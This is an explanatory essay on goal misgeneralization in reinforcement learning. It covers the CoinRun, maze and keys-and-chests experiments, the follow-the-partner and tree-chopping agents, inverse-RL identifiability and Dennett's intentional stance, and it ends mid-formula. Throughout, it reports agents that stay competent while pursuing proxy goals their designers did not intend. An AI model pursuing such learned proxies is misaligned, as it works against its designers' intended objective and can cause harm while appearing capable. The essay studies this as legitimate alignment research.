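# Do Agents in Goal-Misgeneralization Experiments Pursue Wrong Goals or Follow Learned Heuristics?

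## The CoinRun experiment and others like it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system stays competent in a situation its training did not cover, but its competence seems aimed at something other than what its designers wanted. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it, still dodging obstacles, and carried on to the end.

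Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, care about this because it looks like a small-scale version of a problem they worry about, in which a far more capable system could learn the wrong goal from correct training and then pursue it well. How closely the two cases match depends on what the program learned, and the videos fit two descriptions. The program may have acquired a goal, such as getting to the end of the level, or it may have picked up a habit of moving right, which worked in every level it had played and involves no goal.

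### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game. At each step it receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, called the reward. The designers write the reward function, which is the rule that assigns this number. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that led to high reward becomes more likely. The algorithm usually counts later rewards a little less than earlier ones, so agents learn to reach rewards quickly. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

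The policy is the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In the game experiments below, it is a neural network, and training changes its weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory guide to reinforcement learning, notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably and describe a policy as "trying to maximize reward". That phrase is easy to take too literally, because the CoinRun network receives only pixels, not reward, and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. Reward shaped the weights during training, but it has no further influence on what the network does once training stops.

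Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two outputs together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm of this type, with an actor and a critic that share most of one network and branch only near the end. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) points out that the actor can choose actions that the critic rates as poor, because the critic's estimate isn't used to pick actions.

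A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those in which researchers test it. Moving the coin is a shift in this sense, but a new level from the same level generator is not, even if the agent has never seen that exact level.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) originally built CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, to test whether game-playing agents learn to play or merely memorize levels. A program generates the game's levels in practically unlimited numbers. The character starts on the far left and must get past deadly obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their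 training levels, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels.

The benchmark thus emphasized variety, but only in the layout of its levels. The coin was always at the far right, so in every level, reaching the coin meant reaching the end.

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then ran the agents, without further training, in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents generally passed the coin and continued to the end, though they sometimes hit it on the way. To estimate how many of those hits were accidental, the researchers measured how often agents would touch an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the usual summary, that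 the agent "ignores the coin", may be slightly too strong.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the training levels. At 2% the failure was already much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 post, adamShimi, took its graph to show a threefold drop at 2%, and asked why outright failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more common as randomization increased. adamShimi guessed that a little randomization teaches the agent that running right is not enough, without making it good at the alternative.

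The basic result held across training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and other chance elements). jbkjr and Langosco also put a CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published into the modified game, and saw the same behaviour. Jacob Hilton, a member of that team, commented that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He cautioned that his team's agent had trained on an older version of the game that looks slightly different, so the test changed more than the coin's position for that agent.

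The most useful replication is in *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), because they used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agents lacked. They averaged results over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. The failure reappeared, and the agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which is clearer evidence of indifference to the coin than the original baseline gave. They then widened the range of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where it had never encountered one. This suggests that training doesn't have to include every coin position, as long as the positions vary enough that going to the end of the level is no longer good enough.

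The share of levels needed varies from game to game, so the 2% figure should not be treated as a constant. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built similar but simpler maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. A proxy is a feature that coincided with reward in training but may not later, such as the right-hand end of the level. In two of their three games, the failure persisted until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. They also proved a result that explains why a threshold should exist. If reward runs from 0 to 1 and a policy fails completely on one level in a hundred, it loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never remove the failure. Training methods that prioritize the levels where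 the agent falls furthest below the best possible score did better. In the game where cheese usually lay in a corner, all the variants of these methods they tried generalized correctly at 1%.

### Mazes, keys and chests

CoinRun was one of four demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues, and the other three show different failures. In the first maze experiment, Maze I, a mouse has to find cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training and at a random spot in the test, and the mouse went to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

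Maze II tests colour against shape, with position playing no part. The agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training did not determine which of these should count as the goal. It chose colour over shape, going for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the only route to the gem ran through the red line). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to reach lines or yellow objects.

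The description "chose by colour" is only roughly accurate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They had noticed that shrinking the screen image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects to remove the difference. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as measured by counting which object they reached first. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, apparently choosing by shape, while others still preferred the gem.

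The explanation is that the network receives a screen image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Training rewards all of these equally, and which one the agent learns varies with the random seed. Agents' preferences between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). So many of these agents pursued something closer to "whatever shows up in the green grid" than to "yellow things" or "lines", and two agents from the same training procedure could differ on this. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

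The most recent of these experiments complicates the colour result further. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairings of objects. In their mazes, shape mattered more than colour. Some agents were trained on two different target objects in succession, and what they had learned to go for in the first stage still affected their choices after the second. The choices were also fairly orderly. Giving each object a single score for each agent was enough to predict which of two objects that agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. An agent's behaviour outside training can therefore be predictable even when it doesn't match the description a human observer would first give it.

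In Keys and Chests, the fourth demonstration, the agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless and the detour only delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is carrying.

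Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit as well.

Shah and colleagues built a related experiment in which an agent gathers apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself against monsters. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. It still gathered apples, but it collected somewhat more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from "shields when there are monsters" to "shields always".

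### Competent failure and plain failure

These results are notable because the agents remained competent when conditions changed. Trained networks often suffer capability failure, which means that after a distribution shift they no longer behave competently at anything. A CoinRun agent that runs into a saw or gets stuck halfway has failed in this way, but an agent that clears every obstacle and leaves the coin behind is still navigating competently.

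Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. In a three-dimensional world with obstacles, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode and is unknown to it at the start. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, a scripted bot was often present that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then changed the test in two ways.

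| Change at test time | What the agent did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Its view of the world turned upside down | Got stuck near the top of the map | Capability failure |
| A partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order | Followed the partner smoothly from one penalty to the next | Goal misgeneralization |

With the misleading partner, the agent did far worse than a policy that moves at random. Separating the two failures matters in practice because an agent that is stuck or flailing scores around zero, whereas one that navigates well towards the wrong spheres accumulates losses. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent also observed its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout the episode that something was wrong, but it still followed the partner. Training never rewarded following as such, but it did include a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made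 the partner especially prominent to the agent.

Nobody set out to produce this failure; the agent came from another team's research on learning by imitation. Most of the other failures were produced deliberately. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

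The line between the two kinds of failure is also less sharp than it appears in the table. An agent can only be called competent at some task, and in these experiments the observer picks the task after watching the agent. Langosco and colleagues call the goal that an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective, and they propose one for each experiment: moving to the right-hand end, moving to the upper right corner, moving to the yellow object, gathering keys. "It is possible that there exist alternate objectives that also explain this behavior," they write, giving the example of an agent that heads for a tall, left-facing wall. They tested that alternative by using an end wall the agent could walk through and by examining the critic separately, and they gave a formal criterion for when behaviour counts as goal-directed. But to demonstrate the failure, they considered it enough that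 some plausible proxy fits.

The CoinRun agent's goal, if it has one, could be to reach the end of the level, reach the wall, move right, or do something no one has thought of. It may also have no goal at all, since a rule that maps "open ground ahead" to "move right" and "obstacle ahead" to "jump" could produce much the same run past the coin without representing a destination.

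## Why the same behaviour fits many goals, and no goal

A world much smaller than CoinRun can show the difficulty. An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. At each step it can choose left, right or stay. A coin lies in cell 5, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the coin's cell. After training, the agent earns the maximum possible reward by choosing right at every step, even in cell 5, where the wall stops it from moving further.

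At least five descriptions fit this behaviour. The agent may be trying to reach the coin, reach cell 5, touch the right-hand wall, or get as far right as possible. Or it may press "right" whatever is in front of it, without any goal. In training, all five lead to the same button presses, so a recording of the training run, however long, cannot give us reason to prefer one. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible descriptions equally well.

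The descriptions predict different behaviour when the corridor changes. We can change it in three ways, one at a time. In the first, the coin moves to cell 3. In the second, the right-hand wall becomes passable, with empty cells beyond it. In the third, the agent starts in cell 2, and a closed gate separates cells 2 and 3. The gate opens only when the agent steps on a switch in cell 1, so the agent must step left before it can get past the gate. We will assume for now that the agent knows how each altered corridor works.

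| Description | Coin in cell 3 | Wall passable | Step left needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Stops in cell 3 | Stops in cell 5 | Steps left, then goes to cell 5 |
| Reach cell 5 | Goes to cell 5 | Stops in cell 5 | Steps left, then goes to cell 5 |
| Touch the wall | Goes to cell 5 | Stops in cell 5, beside the wall | Steps left, then goes to cell 5 |
| Get as far right as possible | Goes to cell 5 | Goes through the wall and on | Steps left, then goes to cell 5 |
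| Press "right" by reflex | Goes to cell 5 | Goes through the wall and on | Stays in cell 2, pushing at the gate |

Moving the coin, as in the CoinRun experiment, tests whether the agent is pursuing only the coin. If the agent runs past it, four descriptions still fit. The passable wall splits those four into two pairs, but "get as far right as possible" and the reflex still predict the same behaviour, and only the gate separates them. "Reach cell 5" and "touch the wall" predict the same behaviour in all three tests, so telling them apart would take a fourth test, such as a corridor of seven cells.

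*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post, suggests "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" as another goal that would also have worked in CoinRun's training levels. Moving the coin to cell 3 of the corridor doesn't rule out this goal, because an agent walking to cell 5 has to pass through the coin. Moving the coin does count against this goal in CoinRun, where an agent can jump past it.

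### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what reward function an agent is maximizing, given its environment and its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the main obstacle degeneracy, meaning that a great many reward functions make the observed policy optimal.

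Their theorem identifies exactly which ones do. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state (here, each cell), and let γ be the discount per step. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from any state to any other under the agent's policy, and Pₐ the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

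where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every state. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R, or V for short, lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent collects from there if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying V by P − Pₐ compares where the policy leads next with where action a would lead. The condition is therefore that no single departure from the policy leads anywhere better.

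In the corridor, the policy always leads one cell to the right until it reaches the wall, so the condition reduces to V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃ ≤ V₄ ≤ V₅. Any reward function under which value never falls from left to right fits the agent. With a discount of 0.9:

| Reward in cells 1 to 5 | Meaning | Is always pressing "right" optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Only cell 5 counts | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Further right is better | Yes |
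| 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | Cell 3 is good, cell 5 is better | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing is at stake | Yes, and so is every other policy |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Cells 3 and 5 are equally good | No |

The reward function in the last row doesn't fit the behaviour, because an agent that has reached cell 3 would do better to stay. Staying is worth 10 in total, while going on to cell 5 is worth 9.1, since cell 4 gives no reward. The behaviour therefore rules out some reward functions, but infinitely many remain. Constant reward functions fit any behaviour, because every action is optimal when every cell gives the same reward.

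The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field, calls solutions of this sort "just silly" and describes how Ng and Russell avoided them. From the reward functions that fit, they chose one that makes the observed action much better than the next best while keeping rewards small and limited to few states. This would tend to favour 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 over 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The convention is sensible, but the agent's behaviour is not evidence for it, since both reward functions predict the same button presses.

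### What more tests can remove

Some reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ only in scale or by a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 express the same preferences. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the constant reward, which is the same in every state. They use the term experimental unidentifiability when two reward functions both make the observed behaviour optimal but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

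In one illustration, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. This behaviour fits a reward at x alone. It also fits an additional, smaller reward at another square, y, if that reward is enough to draw the agent through y when y lies on a shortest path to x but too little to justify a detour. The agent's behaviour in a second maze, with walls in different places, shows that y does carry a reward. Its behaviour in a third shows roughly how much, because there it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

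Experimental unidentifiability disappears if the experimenter can build any environment from a fixed set of states. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. In each comparison, the agent starts in a state s and can either stay there or move to another state s′, so its choice shows which of the two has more reward. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with some probability and otherwise to the best. The probability at which the agent switches between these options determines that state's reward relative to the two extremes. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

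Amin and Singh consider such total control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square carried a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. With only one maze, even the best of the many variants they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. They proved that observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant.

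Given these results, a patient experimenter can remove the doubt about whether the agent is heading for the coin, cell 5, the wall or the far right. That doubt comes from the narrow training corridor.

If the experimenter swaps the buttons, so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent that aims for the far right and knows about the swap will press "left". The reflex agent will still press "right" and end up in cell 1. If we treat the reflex agent as an optimizer, its behaviour in the original corridor implies that no cell has a higher reward than cell 5, and its behaviour in the swapped corridor implies that no cell has a higher reward than cell 1. But in the original corridor the agent leaves cell 1 and walks through cells 2, 3 and 4, which is optimal only if those cells are just as good. Every cell must therefore carry the same reward.

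Thorough testing of the reflex therefore leads us to infer a constant reward, which is the one case that Amin and Singh set aside. Their definition of success lets an algorithm return any answer if the true reward is constant, because an agent for which all outcomes are equally good may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do. They add that in practice researchers usually study agents they believe to have preferences. That belief is reasonable for a car driver or a mouse, but it presupposes the answer when the question is whether the agent has a goal at all.

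### When training cannot tell goals apart

Training faces the same shortage of information as the observer, because reward alone doesn't favour either of two goals that earn the same amount. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when the situations that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one appear only at test time.

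Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including things its developers can't check. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. The corridor with the coin in cell 5 is ambiguous between the coin, cell 5 and the far right. It is not ambiguous between the coin and a constant reward, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The definition therefore requires more than that both goals fit the trained agent's behaviour.

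Ambiguity does harm only if the goals later diverge. Friedl and colleagues count a second goal as substantially divergent if, under some possible change to the environment, every optimal policy for it does very poorly on the training goal. In the corridor, moving the coin to cell 3 is such a change. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stops at the coin collects a discounted reward of 8.1, while an agent bound for cell 5 passes through the coin's cell once and collects 0.81.

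They then prove that if a training method may produce any agent that acts optimally in training, and the training environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The result establishes that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some high-scoring agents than others. CoinRun agents repeatedly headed for the end of the level across different random seeds, so something other than reward must have made that outcome more likely.

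The same work's definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to act optimally for the training goal in training, and in new conditions to act optimally for some other goal while doing very badly on the original one. If the new conditions include only moved coins and passable walls, the reflex meets this definition, because pressing "right" is then an optimal way to get as far right as possible. With the gate added, the reflex no longer meets it. Whether the label applies therefore depends on the range of tests, and within a suitable range it applies to a reflex as well as to a goal.

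Simplicity might determine which goal an agent learns when several goals would earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues for this, but explicitly presents the argument as an untested intuition. If a goal takes fewer of the network's parameters to encode, more parameters remain free to vary. A larger region of possible networks then implements that goal, and training is more likely to end up inside it. A commenter doubted that the final size of the region matters and suggested looking at the order in which a network learns things. jbkjr and Langosco had made a similar guess about CoinRun, that training favours going to the end of the level because it is such a simple pattern of actions.

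Either guess about which policy training will produce could be right. But we could know the policy completely without knowing the goal behind it, and using simplicity to infer the goal raises a different problem.

### What no test removes

So far, narrowing down the agent's goal has depended on assuming that it acts optimally in every test. In the corridor table, this meant we also assumed that the agent knows how the gate works. Without that assumption, an agent stuck in cell 2 may well be trying to get as far right as possible but not know about the switch.

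In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that the agent is rational. They were concerned with machines that infer human preferences, but their theorem applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. Even an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because some planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Testing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can include its response to each of them.

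When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Running a planner on a reward function yields a policy, so no pair that fits the agent can be much simpler than the agent's policy. They construct three fitting pairs that consist of little more than the policy, so all three are close to this minimum. The first three rows below show these pairs for the corridor agent that always presses "right". The last two rows give a more natural account of the original corridor and its mirror image. The final column shows what would happen if a competent planner replaced the one in each row and the reward function stayed the same.

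| Reward function | Planner | With a competent planner instead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Presses "right" regardless | No prediction, since every action is equally good |
| 1 for pressing "right", otherwise 0 | Takes the most rewarding action at each step | Keeps pressing "right", even against a closed gate |
| −1 for pressing "right", otherwise 0 | Takes the least rewarding action at each step | Avoids pressing "right" |
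| Higher further right | Plans well | Gets as far right as it can, with detours if necessary |
| Lower further right | Plans as badly as possible | Goes to cell 1 and stays there |

In the original corridor, all five rows produce the same walk to the right. The top row expresses the reflex as a reward and a planner. The bottom row, though it looks absurd, is barely longer as a program than the row above it, because it only reverses two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any account of an agent's goal, another account with the opposite goal fits the behaviour equally well and is about as simple. Their proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. A contrived language could make any chosen pair of reward and planner the shortest.

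They did not prove everything the title suggests. To show that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer, rather than just failing to single out the right one, they also need the sensible account of an agent to be markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that this is true for humans. Human biases are systematic but irregular, and a full account would have to get the details right. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers shifted how much those participants would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour.

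The shortest program for someone's behaviour may still work by way of their goals. The degenerate pairs, which are built from that program, would then be slightly longer. Physicists could similarly put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet few have given up on simplicity for that reason. The conjecture also applies poorly to a small game-playing network, which has no human biases to encode. The result about opposite goals is safer because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

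Pairs that yield the same policy also yield the same predictions about the agent as it is, so the choice between them matters little for predicting its behaviour. The choice does matter for questions about the goal apart from the policy, such as which of the agent's actions are mistakes, or what the agent would do if it became better at planning while its goal stayed the same. The rows of the table give completely different answers to these questions.

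People nevertheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. Viewers of the CoinRun videos make such assumptions too. They see an agent clear every obstacle, assume it can notice and reach the coin, and infer that it isn't after the coin. Yet Langosco and colleagues at one point describe an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would mean that its perception failed and its goal was still the coin.

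A similar limit applies to learned heuristics, meaning rules from situation to action that worked in training. The gate test can rule out the simple rule "press right", but not "press right, but if a closed gate is in the way, press left", and a further clause can be added for every other test the agent passes. Tests can therefore eliminate any particular heuristic that someone proposes, but not the claim that some heuristic produced the behaviour. A rule with fifty exceptions is less believable than a rule with one, but how much less is again a matter of judgement that can't be settled from the behaviour.

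### The Keys and Chests agent

The Keys and Chests experiment leaves some doubts about the agent's goal that can be removed and some that can't. If an agent picks up every key before it opens the last chest, its behaviour is consistent with both proposed objectives. One is to collect as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests. The other is adamShimi's "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

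These two descriptions predict different behaviour once the keys are gone. If the agent's goal is to collect keys and chests matter little to it, it has little reason to continue. If the goal has two stages, the agent should go on to open the remaining chests. adamShimi asked which of these happens in the episodes where the agent does not get stuck, and counting the chests opened after the last key is collected would largely answer the question. One could also put a chest beside the agent when it holds a key and the other keys are far away. An agent that strictly follows the two-stage plan would walk past the chest.

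The behaviour also fits a rule that involves no goal, which is to head for the nearest thing that looks like a key, or for a chest if there is none. This rule gives the same order of events as the two-stage plan. It also explains the episodes in which the agent kept trying to reach the icons of the keys it was already carrying, since those look like keys. However, the goal of collecting as many keys as possible explains these episodes too, if the agent mistakes the icons for more keys. The two-stage plan can also explain them, if the agent mistakes the icons for keys it has yet to collect and therefore never reaches the second stage. Hiding the icons would show whether they caused the behaviour, but not which of the three descriptions is correct.

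The agent might even have the intended goal of opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so each extra key let it open another chest. If it still acts as though keys are scarce, it will gather all the keys it can find. On this description, the agent kept its goal in the new levels but misjudged how useful a key is. Researchers could not rule this out just by varying the ratio of keys to chests and recording when the agent stops collecting extra keys. Without an independent limit on how mistaken the agent may be, they could explain any pattern by assuming a different mistaken estimate and the same goal.

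jbkjr and Langosco adopted such a limit when they chose their description. They arrived at "collect as many keys as possible" by applying the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals and as acting sensibly in the light of them.

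## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

Dennett's method limits which beliefs and goals an observer may attribute to a system. In *True Believers* (1981), he says the observer attributes the beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and what it has encountered, and the desires it ought to have. The observer may attribute a false belief only with a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie from someone trustworthy.

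Dennett's rules limit how we can explain the Keys and Chests agent's behaviour. The screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, so an agent that only wants to open chests ought to know when it has enough. The rules still allow the explanation that the agent misjudges how useful a key is, but that misjudgement is an extra assumption, and "collect as many keys as possible" predicts the same behaviour without it.

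Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we use the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Neither helps much with the CoinRun agent when the coin has moved. Someone could calculate every button press from the network's weights, but that amounts to running the program. The design stance gives the wrong prediction, because the designers intended the agent to fetch the coin. In the intentional stance, we can say in one line that the agent is trying to get to the end of the level, and this usually predicts its behaviour correctly.

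According to Dennett, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in a wide range of situations, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, and having a goal requires nothing more. On this view, the CoinRun agent has a wrong goal, and researchers can establish this without looking inside the network.

### Why a predictive pattern counts as real

Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective". This is his answer to the worry that a goal defined in this way exists only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth and so never need to think about beliefs or desires. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss that countless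 other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That is a fact about the world, and only a description of what people want and believe captures it.

CoinRun has a similar regularity. The agent's jumps and pauses differ from level to level, but its runs tend to finish in the same place, which you couldn't tell from a list of its button presses in one level. The description "trying to get to the end of the level" could also have failed to predict behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues distorted the agent's view by changing the contrast, the agent had a capability failure, and the description is little use for predicting an agent that can no longer play.

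In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes the idea more exact with a test from information theory. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots follow a rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) except for a few flipped by chance, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Naming each exception takes about ten bits, so even this crude scheme saves space if fewer than about 90 dots break the rule. Random data have no description shorter than the full listing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if such a description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

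A goal passes this test when attributing it to a system lets an observer predict the system's behaviour with much less calculation. Dennett's example is a vast configuration in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to one simple rule, that could compute chess moves. An observer could predict the configuration by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method is sometimes wrong, because the chess program may play imperfectly, but it takes far less calculation.

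The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer. Both get rich. In CoinRun, Jones might bet that the agent will go to the end of the level. Brown might add that it has a slight tendency to pick up the coin, since agents missed a visible coin a little less often than an invisible one.

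Jacob Hilton told jbkjr and Langosco that the agent is "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". His comment fits this view well, because he was ranking descriptions and made no claim about the contents of the network. However, he only compared the end of the level with the coin as goals, and did not consider whether a description without any goal would describe the agent better.

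Defenders of the view can reply that an agent can both have a goal and run on learned heuristics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The full program searches ahead through possible moves, but this network plays at a high level without any search, reacting only to the current board. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well. Similarly, if researchers found that the CoinRun agent runs on learned heuristics, they would have explained how it pursues its goal, not shown that it lacks one. This is probably the best argument for the view, because the most natural rival description of the agent can then be true without counting against the view.

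### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on the intentional stance. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. They call a model capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean a small amount of extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in the test setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They state that the model need not represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

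The condition about tuning is meant to exclude plain incompetence. If a CoinRun agent had to learn almost from scratch how to recognize and reach a coin in the middle of a level, its failure would be one of capability. The experiments with randomly placed coins suggest that the skill is easy to acquire, but those agents saw such coins from the start of training, so the results don't show how quickly one could retrain a trained agent that runs past the coin. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

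On this view, a goal is always relative to a setting, so in its training levels the CoinRun agent has both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. Shah and colleagues also give an example in which the agent itself changes the setting. Their agent gets reward for chopping trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left, and it keeps learning as it acts. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward, so its behaviour fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing.

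Langosco and colleagues' definition compares two hypotheses about the policy and omits the condition about tuning. The agent hypothesis is that the policy optimizes some reward function, and the device hypothesis is that it is a fixed policy that does not optimize anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than the device hypothesis.

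To state this exactly, let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happened in one episode. The two probabilities are

A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over all reward functions R under consideration,

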